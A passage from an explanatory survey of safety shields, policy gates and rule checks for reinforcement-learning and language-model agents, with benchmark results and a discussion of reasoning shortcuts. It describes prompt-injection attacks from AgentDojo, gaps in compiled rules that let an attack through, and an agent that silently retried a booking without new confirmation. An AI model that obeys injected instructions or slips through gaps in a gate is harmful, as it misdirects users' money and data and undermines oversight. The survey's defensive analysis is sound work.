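with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is now the accepted chance of error. For 99 per cent confidence, δ is 0.01. After 1,000 trials the margin is about 5.1 percentage points, so the risk could be as high as 7.1 per cent, and a cautious shield blocks the manoeuvre. After 10,000 trials the margin is 1.6 points and the risk is at most 3.6 per cent, so the shield allows it. If the observed rate stays at 2 per cent, the decision changes after about 2,950 trials. The manoeuvre is as risky as before, but the engineer now knows enough to allow it.

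The choice of formula also affects when the shield allows a manoeuvre. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use Clopper–Pearson intervals, which are calculated from the exact distribution of the number of failures. With 20 failures in 1,000 trials, this method gives an upper limit of about 3.4 per cent, so the shield would already allow the manoeuvre.

A real shield relies on many intervals being correct at once. Allowing each of 10,000 intervals a one-in-a-million chance of error gives 99 per cent confidence that all are correct. With Hoeffding's inequality, the manoeuvre then needs about 8,060 trials instead of 2,950. The increase is modest because the margin depends on δ only through its logarithm.

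Collecting the data may be the larger problem. At a failure rate of 2 per cent, 10,000 trials would produce about 200 failures, which might be acceptable in a simulator but not on a road. A shield that blocks the manoeuvre also prevents the agent from gathering the data that would justify allowing it.

Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, recompute the shield while the agent learns. In their example, the estimated risk of an action is between 10 and 30 per cent and the limit is 20 per cent. A robust shield uses the upper figure and blocks the action, whereas an optimistic shield uses the lower one and allows it. The optimistic shield lets the agent collect more data, but also lets it take risks that may turn out to be above the limit.

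Their shield also does not track the risk the agent has already taken. It requires only that some sequence of actions over a fixed number of future steps keeps the risk below the limit. The agent can still reach a state where no such sequence exists, and the shield then allows the safest action and those almost as safe.

Brorholt and colleagues assume that the possible transitions are known and that their probabilities never change. If a manoeuvre becomes more dangerous in winter, 10,000 summer trials still give a narrow interval, but it estimates the summer risk, not the winter risk. Some changes also require a different rule. *Adaptive GR(1) Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) concerns repairing a shield's specification.

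### A learned backup policy

In *RECREG*, Goodall and Belardinelli (2026) train two policies together. The task policy learns to earn reward, while the backup policy learns only to avoid violations. Before each action, the shield estimates the risk of a violation if the agent takes that action and the backup policy then takes over. If the risk is too high, the backup policy chooses the action instead. For the car, the backup policy would brake as hard as possible.

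Each step has its own risk limit, and these limits must add up to no more than the overall one. With an overall limit of 5 per cent and 100 steps, an equal division allows 0.05 per cent per step. Goodall and Belardinelli find that this is usually too cautious. They also describe a version that subtracts only the immediate risk of each action from the overall limit and carries the remainder forward.

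RECREG has three modes, which differ in how the shield estimates risk.

| Mode | Source of the risk estimate | When the guarantee applies |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | Known transition probabilities | From the start of training |
| Model-based | Probabilities estimated from observed transitions | With a stated probability, after enough visits to every state and action |
| Model-free | Risk learned directly from experience | Once the estimates have converged |

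In the model-based mode, the number of visits that counts as "enough" grows with (H/ε)², where H is the number of steps the shield looks ahead and ε is at most the risk limit per step. For H = 10 and ε = 0.05 per cent, this factor is 400 million, and the formula also multiplies it by the number of states. That many visits is sufficient in the worst case. Far fewer may work in practice, but then the theorem does not apply. The model-free guarantee does not limit how many violations occur before the estimates converge.

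All three modes assume that the risk of a dangerous action becomes apparent within H steps. Goodall and Belardinelli give the example of a car that is too close to an obstacle to stop and will hit it within a bounded time. In the traffic-light example, a car at d = 2, v = 3 crosses the line on its second step even if it brakes, so looking only one step ahead would miss the danger.

They compared the exact mode with ProbShield, which is also given the probabilities but divides the risk budget among the possible next states, as the robust shield does. The table shows the average reward and then the share of safe episodes.

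| Task | Required safety | RECREG | ProbShield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Media streaming | 96% | −21.4 / 95.1% | −26.0 / 99.0% |
| Bridge crossing | 95% | 1.00 / 100% | 0.93 / 97.8% |
| Colour bomb grid | 99% | 26.3 / 99.7% | 19.0 / 98.5% |
| Small Pacman | 99% | 0.995 / 99.7% | 0.966 / 99.3% |

RECREG earned more reward on every task. It was also safer on every task except media streaming, where taking more risk may partly explain its higher reward. Each method fell below the requirement once, by no more than the reported uncertainty. ProbShield preserves the best possible reward in theory, but its agent has to learn how to divide the budget as well as how to act, which makes learning harder. The robust shield may have the same difficulty on larger problems.

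The other two modes also reached the required safety in almost all the small environments, and most of the exceptions were among the larger of these. For high-dimensional tasks, Goodall and Belardinelli replace the tables of states with DreamerV3, a system that uses neural networks to learn to predict its environment. In one test, on the Atari game Seaquest, a submarine had to surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver. This version earned more reward than the alternatives and rarely broke the rule, but its guarantee depends on how accurately the networks predict the game.

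### An Open RAN controller that learns from past decisions

*Demystifying Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) presents DeRAN, a controller for Open RAN, a type of mobile network that lets outside software control its radio equipment. One of DeRAN's tasks is to divide radio capacity between three groups of users every half second. DeRAN distils a trained neural network into short formulas and if-then rules that replace it, much as VIPER replaces a neural network with decision trees. It then runs two checks on each action before the action takes effect.

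The first check corrects each action separately, using limits from the network's specifications and no past data. For example, it rescales the three shares if they add up to more than 100 per cent. The check suits capacity limits, which depend only on the current action, but it cannot predict whether a permitted split will cause delays a few seconds later.

The second check is for such delayed effects. A small neural network, trained on logged decisions and their outcomes, estimates the risk of poor service. If the estimate is above a threshold set from past scores, DeRAN searches a bank of past decisions that led to acceptable service and repeats the one made in the most similar conditions.

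Lu and colleagues tested DeRAN on an indoor 5G network with 14 smartphones. The table shows how often users received too little data or waited too long for it when the team removed each check.

| Controller | Too little data | Too much delay |
|---|---|---|
| Original neural network | 7.4% | 1.5% |
| DeRAN with both checks | 3.6% | 0.6% |
| Without the correction rules | 12.0% | 5.9% |
| Without past decisions | 6.8% | 10.7% |
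| Without either check | 17.6% | 15.8% |

Both checks helped. With them, DeRAN provided better service than the network it was distilled from, although it earned only 78 per cent of that network's reward. On a second task, deciding when to switch a phone to another cell, removing the bank of past decisions raised the 99th-percentile delay across steps from 135 to 265 milliseconds.

These results do not guarantee that DeRAN will prevent future violations. A decision in the bank worked once under similar but not identical conditions, and it can fail when reused if demand then develops differently. The risk estimator can also miss a danger that is absent from its logs. In that case DeRAN does not use the bank, and the action takes effect after passing only the correction rules. A classical shield, by contrast, can block an action whose bad outcome has never occurred, if the model of the environment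 includes that outcome.

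## Rules that language-model agents consult or must pass before acting

A language-model agent acts by calling tools, which are programs that do things such as book a flight, send an email or open a car window. Computing a shield for such an agent would require a model of everything that customers, websites and other programs might do next, so engineers mostly write rules that check one proposed tool call at a time, sometimes along with a record of what came before it. From least to most binding, these rules can appear as text in the agent's context, change the scores of the options it considers, or run in a separate program that allows or blocks the call.

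### Rules that return as advice

*WALL-E 2.0* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) learns rules from wrong predictions. Before its agent acts in a game, a language model serving as a world model predicts whether the action will succeed. The predictions rely on common sense, which fails when the game has unusual mechanics, such as cows that shoot arrows.

WALL-E 2.0 learns by repeating four steps. It first compares predicted with actual outcomes and collects the mismatches. A language model then reads the recent history and proposes rules, such as "if no table is nearby, making an item fails". It also records which materials each item requires and where the agent has seen things. Next, it translates the rules and records into short Python functions. Finally, a pruning step keeps the rule that corrects the most wrong predictions, then the one that corrects the most of those remaining, and so on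 up to a fixed number of rules.

The pruning step counts the wrong predictions a rule corrects but not the correct ones it spoils. Suppose the world model predicted that 28 attempts to make an item would succeed, and 8 of them failed. The rule "making an item always fails" corrects all 8 errors, so it is preferred to a careful rule that corrects 6, even though it also spoils 20 correct predictions. A language model is unlikely to propose a rule that its own record so clearly contradicts, but subtler mistakes of this kind could pass the pruning step.

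During planning, the rules override the world model's prediction wherever the two disagree. If the final prediction is that an action will fail, the agent receives an explanation and a suggestion, then proposes another action. After a set number of attempts, the latest proposal goes ahead even if the rules still predict failure, so the agent can treat them as advice. This is sensible in a game, where a failed action usually does little harm and the rule may be wrong, but it would be a poor way to enforce a prohibition.

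Zhou and colleagues tested WALL-E 2.0 on Mars, a Minecraft-like game with altered mechanics. Averaging their results for the seven altered worlds gives WALL-E 2.0 a reward of 6.7, compared with 5.5 for IfR, an earlier method that keeps its learned rules as text. On a score that gives more weight to rare achievements, WALL-E 2.0 averages 15.2 per cent and IfR 6.6. Much of that gap comes from a single world, where they scored 50.8 and 11.0. Without it, the averages are 9.3 and 5.9. IfR earned slightly more reward than WALL-E 2.0 in all three worlds that combined exactly two kinds of change. DreamerV3 earned more reward than either, at 7.9, but it trained for a million steps in each world, compared with 5,600 for WALL-E 2.0.

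The learned rules eventually corrected 92.3 per cent of a collection of the world model's initial mistakes. After four rounds of learning, the agent completed 98 per cent of the 134 simulated household tasks in ALFWorld. The first version of WALL-E had completed 95 per cent, or about four fewer tasks.

The advice can also come from a written policy instead of experience. Bouchekir, Safin and Bueno Momcilovic (2026), in *From Natural Language Policies to Executable Obligations*, compile the policy of an in-car assistant into rules that calculate what the agent still has to do. One rule requires the assistant to close every window that is open more than 20 per cent when it turns on the air conditioning. If the driver's window is open 25 per cent, the front passenger's 100 per cent, and the rear windows 0 and 10 per cent, the program returns two commands, to close the two front windows. The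 program also simulates the agent's proposed actions, so it would catch a plan that opens all the windows to 50 per cent with the air conditioning on.

The agent revises its draft until the program finds no fault or the permitted rounds run out. If a definite fault remains, the agent revises once more, and the algorithm then releases the draft even if the fault is still there. On 30 hidden test tasks, the agent succeeded in 66.7 per cent of single attempts, against 60.0 per cent for the organisers' baseline. It solved 53.3 per cent of the tasks on all three attempts, against 50.0 per cent, a difference of one task. It used more than four times as many tokens as the baseline.

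### Rules that change the scores

Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Neuro-Symbolic Synergy for World Modeling* that putting rules in a model's context gives weak results because smaller or heavily fine-tuned models often ignore them. Their system, NeSyS, applies the rules directly to the world model's candidate predictions, so the model never has to read them.

The language model gives each candidate outcome i a probability pᵢ. Each rule j is a Python function that gives the candidate a score eᵢⱼ, normally between −1 and 1, and has a weight wⱼ. The adjusted score is

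p̃ᵢ = pᵢ × exp(γ Σ wⱼ eᵢⱼ)

and NeSyS chooses the candidate with the highest one. The default γ is 1 plus the difference between the largest and smallest values of ln pᵢ.

Suppose an agent is predicting what happens if it clicks "search" on a shopping site. The language model gives 0.8 to "the page stays the same" and 0.2 to "a results page appears", so γ is 1 + ln 4, or about 2.39. A rule with weight 1 scores the first outcome −1 and the second 0. The first falls to 0.8 × e^(−2.39), or about 0.07, while the second stays at 0.2 and now ranks first. With this γ, a full penalty of weight 1 always puts the model's top-ranked outcome below any candidate that the rules don't change. But if the rule's weight were 0.3, the first outcome would fall only to 0.39 and would still rank first. The rule is therefore a soft constraint, whose strength depends on weights that NeSyS fits to a development set.

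NeSyS groups the world model's errors on that set, and GPT-5-mini writes a rule for each group. NeSyS keeps a rule only if it improves accuracy on the same set. This check protects against overly broad rules better than WALL-E 2.0's pruning does. NeSyS then fine-tunes the language model mainly on cases the rules do not cover, drops rules that have become harmful, and writes new ones for the remaining errors.

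The tests were multiple-choice questions about what happens next in ScienceWorld, a text game with elementary science tasks, and WebShop, a simulated online shop. The table shows the percentage of correct answers before and after fine-tuning. The column for rules in context uses the first version of WALL-E.

| Test and model | Language model alone | Rules in context | Rules alone | NeSyS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
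| ScienceWorld, Llama 1B | 32.3 → 61.7 | 38.3 → 59.5 | 46.9 → 54.7 | 48.8 → 68.3 |
| ScienceWorld, Qwen 4B | 46.9 → 68.5 | 50.8 → 68.1 | 50.0 → 58.4 | 58.6 → 71.0 |
| WebShop, Llama 1B | 22.2 → 45.9 | 22.1 → 46.1 | 83.4 → 91.5 | 80.9 → 92.2 |
| WebShop, Qwen 4B | 28.9 → 46.1 | 30.3 → 46.2 | 68.9 → 90.8 | 74.4 → 92.6 |

Putting the rules in the model's context made almost no difference on WebShop and, after fine-tuning, slightly reduced accuracy on ScienceWorld. This fits the explanation that small models don't use rules given this way. However, the WebShop results mostly reflect the quality of the rules, which alone were nearly as accurate as the rules and model combined, and more accurate for Llama before fine-tuning. On ScienceWorld, the rules and the model complement each other. NeSyS also outperformed models fine-tuned on all the ScienceWorld data (64.4 and 68.3 per cent) while using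 45 per cent of it.

These figures measure the quality of predictions, and better predictions help an agent only if it uses them to choose its actions. Zhao and colleagues report that looking one step ahead with NeSyS improved an agent's reward on WebShop. The method does not stop the agent from taking a forbidden action.

### NOMOS: from a policy to a gate

A gate is a program that checks each tool call and blocks those that break a rule. In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) build a gate automatically from a written policy. Their main tests use τ²-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves simulated airline or shop customers under a supplied policy.

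NOMOS splits the airline policy into clauses, such as "Basic economy flights cannot be modified." A language model with 26 billion parameters then picks a condition for each clause from a fixed list, along with the tools that the condition should apply to. For the clause above, it picks "the cabin is basic economy" and the tool that updates a reservation's flights. The model processes the whole policy five times, and NOMOS keeps the rules that a majority of the runs produce.

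Prohibitions block a call while a condition holds, and preconditions block a call until a condition is met, such as the customer confirming. When information about the condition is missing, a prohibition lets the call through, but a precondition blocks it. In NOMOS, preconditions are the preferred form for clauses about confirmation and authorisation.

Before the vote, NOMOS checks whether each rule can work at all. The basic-economy rule passes because the tool exists and accepts the reservation number needed to look up the cabin. One rule that failed was produced by the language model from a clause about authenticating customers. It blocked every tool until the customer was authenticated, including the two tools that perform authentication, so the agent could never have used any tool. NOMOS removed those two tools from the rule. Another rule that failed would have required the customer's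 confirmation just to look up a flight's status.

These checks repaired or rejected 29 of the 79 candidate rules for the airline and 7 of the 53 for the shop. After the vote and the merging of duplicates, 10 airline rules and 5 shop rules remained. In a separate run without checks, 8 of 14 airline rules and 3 of 5 shop rules could not work. But the checks test each rule separately, so two rules that each block the tool needed to satisfy the other would both pass.

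The finished gate uses no language model. It takes its facts only from tool results and the user's messages, so its record does not change if the agent writes "the customer has approved this". Each confirmation covers only one attempt at a change. In one recorded conversation, a booking failed because of a formatting error and the agent silently tried again. The gate blocked the second attempt, and the agent passed the customer to a human instead of asking for another "yes".

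Yu and colleagues measured violations with separate rules they wrote by hand, covering 16 airline clauses and 11 shop clauses. The table shows the effect of the gate.

| | Airline, no gate | Airline, gate | Shop, no gate | Shop, gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calls that could change data | 353 | 116 | 611 | 582 |
| Share of these that broke a clause | 66.3% | 2.6% | 30.8% | 6.9% |
| Tasks completed | 39.2% | 47.6% | 52.4% | 50.2% |
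| Tasks completed without a violation | 32.4% | 47.6% | 41.0% | 47.8% |

The airline agent made far fewer changes with the gate but completed at least as many tasks, because a forbidden cancellation or booking change usually counts as a failure anyway. For the shop, the gain in the last row almost disappears if one "yes" may cover several announced changes, though violations still fall from 13.6 to 5.3 per cent.

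The language model found rules in only 6 of the 8 sections of the airline policy and 8 of the 12 sections of the shop's. When Yu and colleagues replayed the conversations recorded without a gate, the compiled rules blocked 97.4 per cent of the airline calls that the hand-written rules blocked, but only 80.5 per cent of the shop calls. Of the 40 violations that remained in the shop, 21 involved two clauses that were never turned into rules.

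### Blocking attacks and ordinary work

The source of the gate's facts matters most under prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads. In one test from AgentDojo, a benchmark of such attacks, a user asks the agent to pay a bill stored in a file, and the file contains an instruction to send money to the attacker. NOMOS allows payments only to recipients named by the user or listed in the transaction history, so it blocks the transfer however persuasive the text is. But in the version of the task without an attack, the real account number appears only in the file, so the gate blocks the legitimate payment too.

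AgentDojo has no written policies, so Yu and colleagues wrote one for each of its four settings.

| Setting | Successful attacks, without → with gate | Ordinary tasks completed, without → with gate |
|---|---|---|
| Banking | 46.5% → 0.0% | 79.2% → 70.8% |
| Travel | 10.0% → 3.6% | 75.0% → 70.0% |
| Office work | 7.3% → 0.0% | 87.5% → 65.0% |
| Slack messaging | 70.5% → 0.0% | 90.5% → 14.3% |

On Slack, users normally ask the agent for things like a summary of an article that a colleague posted. The agent then has to open a link that the user never named, and an attack involves exactly the same kind of action. A rule based on who named the target cannot distinguish the two, so the gate made the agent almost useless there. The zero for banking also doesn't cover every injected payment. In 8 of 288 attack tests, the agent sent one to someone already in the user's transaction history, which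 the policy permits.

### Cedar and FORGE

NOMOS has its own small rule format. In *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026) instead translate policies into Cedar, an existing language for access rules that people can read and software can analyse. One language model writes the rules. Cedar's tools then reject faulty syntax, references to things that do not exist, conflicting rules and rules that can never have any effect. Another language model compares the result with the original text, and the first revises the rules.

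Mondl and colleagues tried this on an 88-rule policy for an agent that works with medical records. The researchers who wrote the policy had coded 23 of its rules by hand. Mondl and colleagues replayed recorded runs through their Cedar rules, which blocked at a higher rate than the hand-coded ones, and they conclude that their translation covers more of the policy. This is weak evidence of coverage, since a rule that denied everything would block even more.

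Across the three test conditions combined, the Cedar rules blocked 253 of the 259 ordinary runs in which the agent tried to write to a record, and all 99 such runs with adversarial prompts. Among runs that try to write, then, the rules barely distinguish normal work from attacks. Two of the rules that fired most often require the agent to restate the patient's identity and obtain confirmation before writing. The blocks may well be correct under the policy, and a live agent might recover by asking for confirmation, but a replay cannot show whether it would. Mondl and colleagues did not measure how many tasks an agent could still complete.

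Cedar keeps no memory between requests, so a rule such as "check for allergies before prescribing" needs another program to store what has happened. In FORGE, which Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) present in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, the history is part of the logic. FORGE records messages, tool calls and results as a graph, with a link wherever one event may have influenced another. Its rules are in Datalog, a logic language in which a rule can refer to itself. For example,

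DependsOn(e, e′) ∧ Tainted(e′) → Tainted(e)

means that an event is tainted if it depends on a tainted one. A matching rule tracks secrets. A third rule uses both results to block an email:

ExternalSend(a) ∧ Tainted(a) ∧ HasSecret(a) → Deny(a)

Suppose an agent reads a document from an outside vendor, then a confidential file, and then tries to email someone outside the company. FORGE blocks the email because it is tainted by the vendor's untrusted document and also depends on a secret. If the agent had read only the vendor's document, FORGE would allow the same email. Checking only the email tool and its recipient would give the same result in both cases.

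The link records only that one event may have influenced another. If everything the agent has read counts as a possible influence, an agent that has read both files cannot send an outsider even "the meeting is at three". Missing facts matter here as they do in NOMOS. Datalog treats whatever it cannot derive as false, so an unlabelled secret gets out, and a call that needs approval is blocked if the approval was not recorded.

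FORGE can also translate a written policy into Datalog. Yu and colleagues cite a result in which it raised successful trials from 52 to 88 out of 90 on six selected τ²-bench tasks. These six tasks provide little evidence of how well the translation would handle a whole policy.

### When the formal rule differs from the written one

A gate can guarantee that no call its rules forbid takes effect, provided that every call passes through the gate, the facts it uses are correct and the software works. Even this narrow guarantee needs testing, because one of the shop violations in NOMOS was a call that the live gate had admitted but the same rules rejected on replay.

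None of these systems proves that its formal rules match the written policy. Palumbo and colleagues assume that the policy given to FORGE represents what the user intended. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls verifying this match an open research problem. A proof would need a second formal statement of what people wanted, which someone would also have to translate correctly.

The sentence about basic economy shows how a translation can go wrong without any visible fault. NOMOS turned it into

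basic economy → do not call the update tool

But the same tool also changes the cabin, and another clause lets basic-economy passengers change cabin if they keep their flights. The intended rule was closer to

basic economy ∧ flights change → do not call the update tool

The first version passed every check because it names a real condition and a real tool. Yu and colleagues examined the calls it would have refused in conversations that had succeeded without a gate. All 15 were attempts to change only the cabin. A language-model judge objected to 11 of them on other grounds, such as how the agent had presented the price, but refusing the other four would plainly have been wrong.

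Their main comparison could not reveal this error because the hand-written rules, which agreed with all 228 of the compiled rules' refusals on the airline recordings, contain the same misreading. The misreading also affects the count of violations without the gate, where 10 of the 234 airline violations were cabin changes that broke no other clause. Removing them lowers the rate only from 66.3 to 63.5 per cent, so the overall result stands. However, agreement between two rule sets is poor evidence that they match the policy if the same people could have misread it twice.

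Translating a policy into a rule can also reverse its meaning. A telecoms policy required the agent to check that a bill was overdue before requesting payment, but the compiler produced a rule that blocked payment requests while a bill was overdue. NOMOS caught this error by replaying old conversations, because the rule would have blocked 47 of the 49 payment requests in the successful ones. The replay raises a warning only when a rule blocks at least 90 per cent of a tool's calls in successful conversations, so it missed the basic-economy error.

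Rules that are too weak are harder to find this way because they block too few actions. The travel policy allowed a calendar event only if the user had requested its title and participants, but the compiled rule checked only that the user had asked for some change. One attack used this gap to create an event.

Sometimes the written policy has no single correct translation. The airline policy requires the agent to "obtain explicit user confirmation" before updating a booking. NOMOS requires one confirmation per change, while the judge accepted one for a whole announced batch and therefore considered 48 of the 109 refusals examined across the airline and the shop unjustified. Both readings are plausible, so somebody with authority over the policy has to choose.

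### Fixed rules for the clear cases

Engineers can translate only the definite parts of a policy into fixed rules and leave the rest to a language model. *EndoGov* (Dai, Shi and colleagues, 2026) uses this division to sort patients with endometrial cancer into four risk groups. Medical guidelines contain a few mandatory overrides. For example, a tumour with a confirmed mutation in the gene POLE belongs in the low-risk group even if it looks aggressive under the microscope. A model trained for average accuracy can miss this override because such mutations are rare and a tumour's appearance usually matters a great deal.

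In EndoGov, three components first produce reports on the tissue, the molecular data and the clinical record. If the reports trigger a mandatory rule, that rule determines the answer. Otherwise, a language model decides with the relevant guideline passages in its context. What the model may decide therefore varies from patient to patient, and replacing it does not change compliance with the mandatory rules. In the driving example, a mandatory rule would determine the action if there were a red light or a pedestrian, and the model would decide otherwise.

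On 541 cases, EndoGov was right 94.3 per cent of the time. It broke a mandatory rule in 0.93 per cent of the cases that triggered one. On a second set of 95 cases, it scored 84.2 per cent, while neural networks transferred without retraining scored below 31 per cent. The correct answers in that set came from the guidelines, which favours a system that executes them. The result shows that the rules still worked on new data, but it does not show that patients would do better.

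Dai and colleagues trace most of the remaining failures to errors in detecting molecular findings. If the molecular component misses a POLE mutation, the override does not apply, and the patient's case goes to the language model as if it were unclear.

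## Models that satisfy the rules with the wrong concepts

When EndoGov misses a mutation, it can put a patient in the wrong risk group, and the error will show up in a test on labelled cases. But a learner can also give correct answers and obey every rule while its propositions do not mean what their names suggest. Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2026) call this a reasoning shortcut in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*.

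In these systems, a network turns an image into propositions, and a logical layer derives the answer from them. Labelling every proposition in every image is expensive, so the training examples usually give only the final answer. The network can therefore reach a low training loss with any set of propositions that leads to the right answers.

### Exchanging a red light and a pedestrian

Suppose the car must stop if there is a red light or a pedestrian, and may drive otherwise. A network has learned to report every red light as "pedestrian" and every pedestrian as "red light". Later, someone installs the same network in an ambulance, which may pass a red light in an emergency if no pedestrian is on the road.

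| On the road | Network reports | Normal driving: correct action → network's action | Emergency: correct action → network's action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red light only | pedestrian only | stop → stop | drive → stop |
| Pedestrian only | red light only | stop → stop | stop → drive |
| Both | both | stop → stop | stop → stop |
| Neither | neither | drive → drive | drive → drive |

In normal driving, the actions are correct in all four scenes, so swapping the two concepts does not raise the training loss. More examples of normal driving would not help, even if they covered every combination and were all labelled correctly. The only visible sign is that the car reports a red light when it stops for a pedestrian. In an emergency, the ambulance waits at red lights on clear roads and drives at pedestrians, because it applies a correct emergency rule to the swapped concepts.

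The exchange is one of many possible shortcuts. Three of the four scenes require stopping, and the network can describe each of them with any of the three reports that lead to "stop". This gives 3³ = 27 mappings from scenes to reports, of which 26 are wrong. Marconato and colleagues note that, in general, M combinations of propositions that lead to the same answer multiply the number of mappings by M^M. In one of the 26 wrong mappings, the network reports "red light only" whenever the car should stop, so an ambulance with that network would never stop in an emergency.

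### Satisfying "if P then Q" by never asserting P

A rule "if P then Q" holds whenever P is false, so a network can satisfy it by never predicting P. This is most likely when the rule is the main source of information about Q. In *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*, Takemura and Inoue (2026) tested this on handwritten digits. They removed all the labels for 6 and supplied a rule instead: if an image looks like a 9 when turned upside down, it is a 6. The network had labelled nines, so in principle it could learn from them what a 6 looks like.

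| Method | All digits: accuracy | Sixes recognised | Upside-down sixes not called 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network, no rule | 88.4% | 0.0% | 33.0% |
| Semantic loss | 76.1% | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Logic Tensor Networks | 60.5% | 7.8% | 99.6% |
| DeepStochLog | 97.0% | 97.7% | 35.0% |
| Takemura and Inoue's method | 96.7% | 92.3% | 77.7% |

Without the rule, the network classified two thirds of the upside-down sixes as 9, so the rule's premise was usually true and the network could have learned from it. With the semantic loss, the network never classified them as 9. Because the premise was then always false, the rule held for every six in the test, even though the network recognised none of them. The gradient of the semantic loss lowers the probability of the premise as well as raising that of the conclusion, and the upside-down images had no labels to counteract this.

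Takemura and Inoue's method translates the logic into arithmetic differently. If P and Q have truth values p and q, their measure of how far "if P then Q" is violated amounts to p − q, or zero if q is larger. Raising q therefore reduces the violation as much as lowering p by the same small amount. With the semantic loss, the pressure to raise q weakens as p falls, so a network that has started to suppress the premise is pushed less and less to learn the conclusion. This difference may explain part of the improvement. Takemura and Inoue instead argue that their encoding forces each proposition close to true or false, so that the network has to classify the digit. But a definite "not 9" also satisfies the rule, and their network gave that answer for 78 per cent of the upside-down sixes.

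DeepStochLog, an existing system based on probabilistic grammars, recognised more of the sixes. When the researchers hid the nines instead, it recognised 96.2 per cent of them, against 65.6 per cent for the new method. On USPS, another set of handwritten digits, the two methods recognised only 56.6 and 42.4 per cent of the sixes.

### Counting the mappings that the rules permit

An engineer can check before training whether the rules can be satisfied with the wrong concepts. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* treats this as a constraint satisfaction problem, which means finding values for unknowns that satisfy a list of conditions. Here the unknowns are the labels that the network attaches to each kind of image. If the intended assignment of labels is the only one that satisfies the conditions, the rules permit no shortcut.

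In a small example from the paper, the images show the digits 0 to 3, and the network must use each of the four labels for exactly one digit. There are two rules:

- The labels for images of 0 and 3 add up to 3.
- The labels for images of 1 and 2 add up to 3.

Only two pairs of labels add up to 3, namely 0 with 3 and 1 with 2. Either pair can go to the images of 0 and 3, and the other pair then goes to the images of 1 and 2. Each pair can be in either order, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 mappings.

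| Label for images of 0 | Images of 1 | Images of 2 | Images of 3 | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | intended |
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 | shortcut |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 | shortcut |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | shortcut |
| 1 | 0 | 3 | 2 | shortcut |
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 2 | shortcut |
| 2 | 0 | 3 | 1 | shortcut |
| 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 | shortcut |

Adding the constraint "images of 1 have the label 1" leaves the mappings in the first and third rows. (The paper's introduction gives the number of remaining mappings as four, but its worked example agrees with the count of two.) Adding "images of 0 have the label 0" leaves only the intended mapping.

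A solver can do this for larger problems. The engineer writes down the rules and the intended mapping, then asks the solver for any other mapping that satisfies the rules. If the solver finds one, the repair algorithm picks a kind of image on which the two mappings differ, adds the correct label for that kind as a new constraint, and runs the solver again.

Shortcuts of this sort come from symmetries in the rules. Exchanging the labels 1 and 2 in the example changes neither sum, just as exchanging "red" and "pedestrian" does not change "red or pedestrian". Checking every exchange of two labels can still miss some shortcuts. Suppose the digits are 0 to 2, and the rules require the label for 1 to be one more than the label for 0, and the label for 2 to be one more than the label for 1, with 0 following 2. The labels for the three digits can then be (0, 1, 2), (1, 2, 0) or (2, 0, 1). Two of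 these mappings are wrong, but a check of exchanges would find neither, because no exchange of two labels turns one mapping into another.

Deciding whether a set of rules is free of shortcuts is co-NP-complete, like checking a rule about a ReLU network. The solver still took less than 0.6 seconds on each of eight benchmark tasks, although its search was capped at 10,000 mappings. It reached that limit on BDD-OIA, a task with real dashcam images, but the researchers had given it only a few synthetic samples, so the full dataset may permit far fewer mappings.

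Repairing BDD-OIA took 21 added constraints for a network with 21 outputs, which amounts to specifying the meaning of every output by hand. On a synthetic driving task with the same number of outputs, the algorithm had not removed all the shortcuts after 100 rounds. This result is hard to explain because the algorithm, as described, fixes a different output each round, so 21 rounds should always be enough.

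### When one mapping remains and training still misses it

Training can fail to find the intended mapping even when the rules permit no other. Takemura and Inoue trained networks on sums of the digits 0 to 4, starting with four equations: 0 + 0 = 0, 0 + 1 = 1, 2 + 3 = 5 and 2 + 4 = 6. These determine the labels for 0 and 1, but images of 2, 3 and 4 can be labelled (2, 3, 4), (3, 2, 3) or (4, 1, 2). Adding 0 + 2 = 2 determines the label for 2, and therefore the labels for 3 and 4. The table shows how many digits the networks recognised. NeurASP, which combines a network with a logic solver, appears twice because the researchers wrote its rules in two ways.

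| Equations | Mappings permitted | Semantic loss | NeurASP, using arithmetic | NeurASP, listing digit pairs | Takemura and Inoue's method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original four | 3 | 19.1% | 41.0% | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| With 0 + 2 = 2 | 1 | 19.1% | 41.1% | 97.4% | 68.3% |
| With 0 + 3 = 3 and 0 + 4 = 4 as well | 1 | 27.1% | 99.5% | 99.3% | 99.5% |

A shortcut should score about 41 per cent, because both wrong mappings label only images of 0 and 1 correctly, and these make up roughly two fifths of the test set. The network trained with the semantic loss scored lower than any network that satisfied the four equations could. It therefore did not get the sums right, so its failure is not a reasoning shortcut in the strict sense.

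The last two equations add no logical information, yet they raised the new method's score from 68.3 to 99.5 per cent, probably because they give the network more direct evidence about 3 and 4. The way the rules are written also mattered. With five equations, NeurASP more than doubled its score when its program listed digit pairs instead of using arithmetic. Takemura and Inoue's printed example goes further and names the intended digits for each sum, as in "if the sum is 5, the digits are 2 and 3". Some of their method's advantage may come from writing the rules this way instead of from the new arithmetic.

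### Labels and prototypes

The most direct remedy is to label some of the propositions. In the example with eight mappings, two well-chosen labels are enough. Learning that images of 0 have the label 0 removes six mappings, and learning the label for 1 removes the seventh. With r possible labels and m permitted mappings, identifying the right mapping takes at least logᵣ m questions, rounded up, which is also two here. In less favourable cases, one has to ask about every kind of image on which the mappings disagree.

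This count assumes that labelling one image is enough to correct the model on all images of the same kind. A flexible network can instead learn the labelled images separately and keep using the shortcut on the rest. Marconato and colleagues warn that, in the worst case, ruling out every shortcut requires labels for every combination of propositions, or about two million combinations for 21 yes-or-no propositions.

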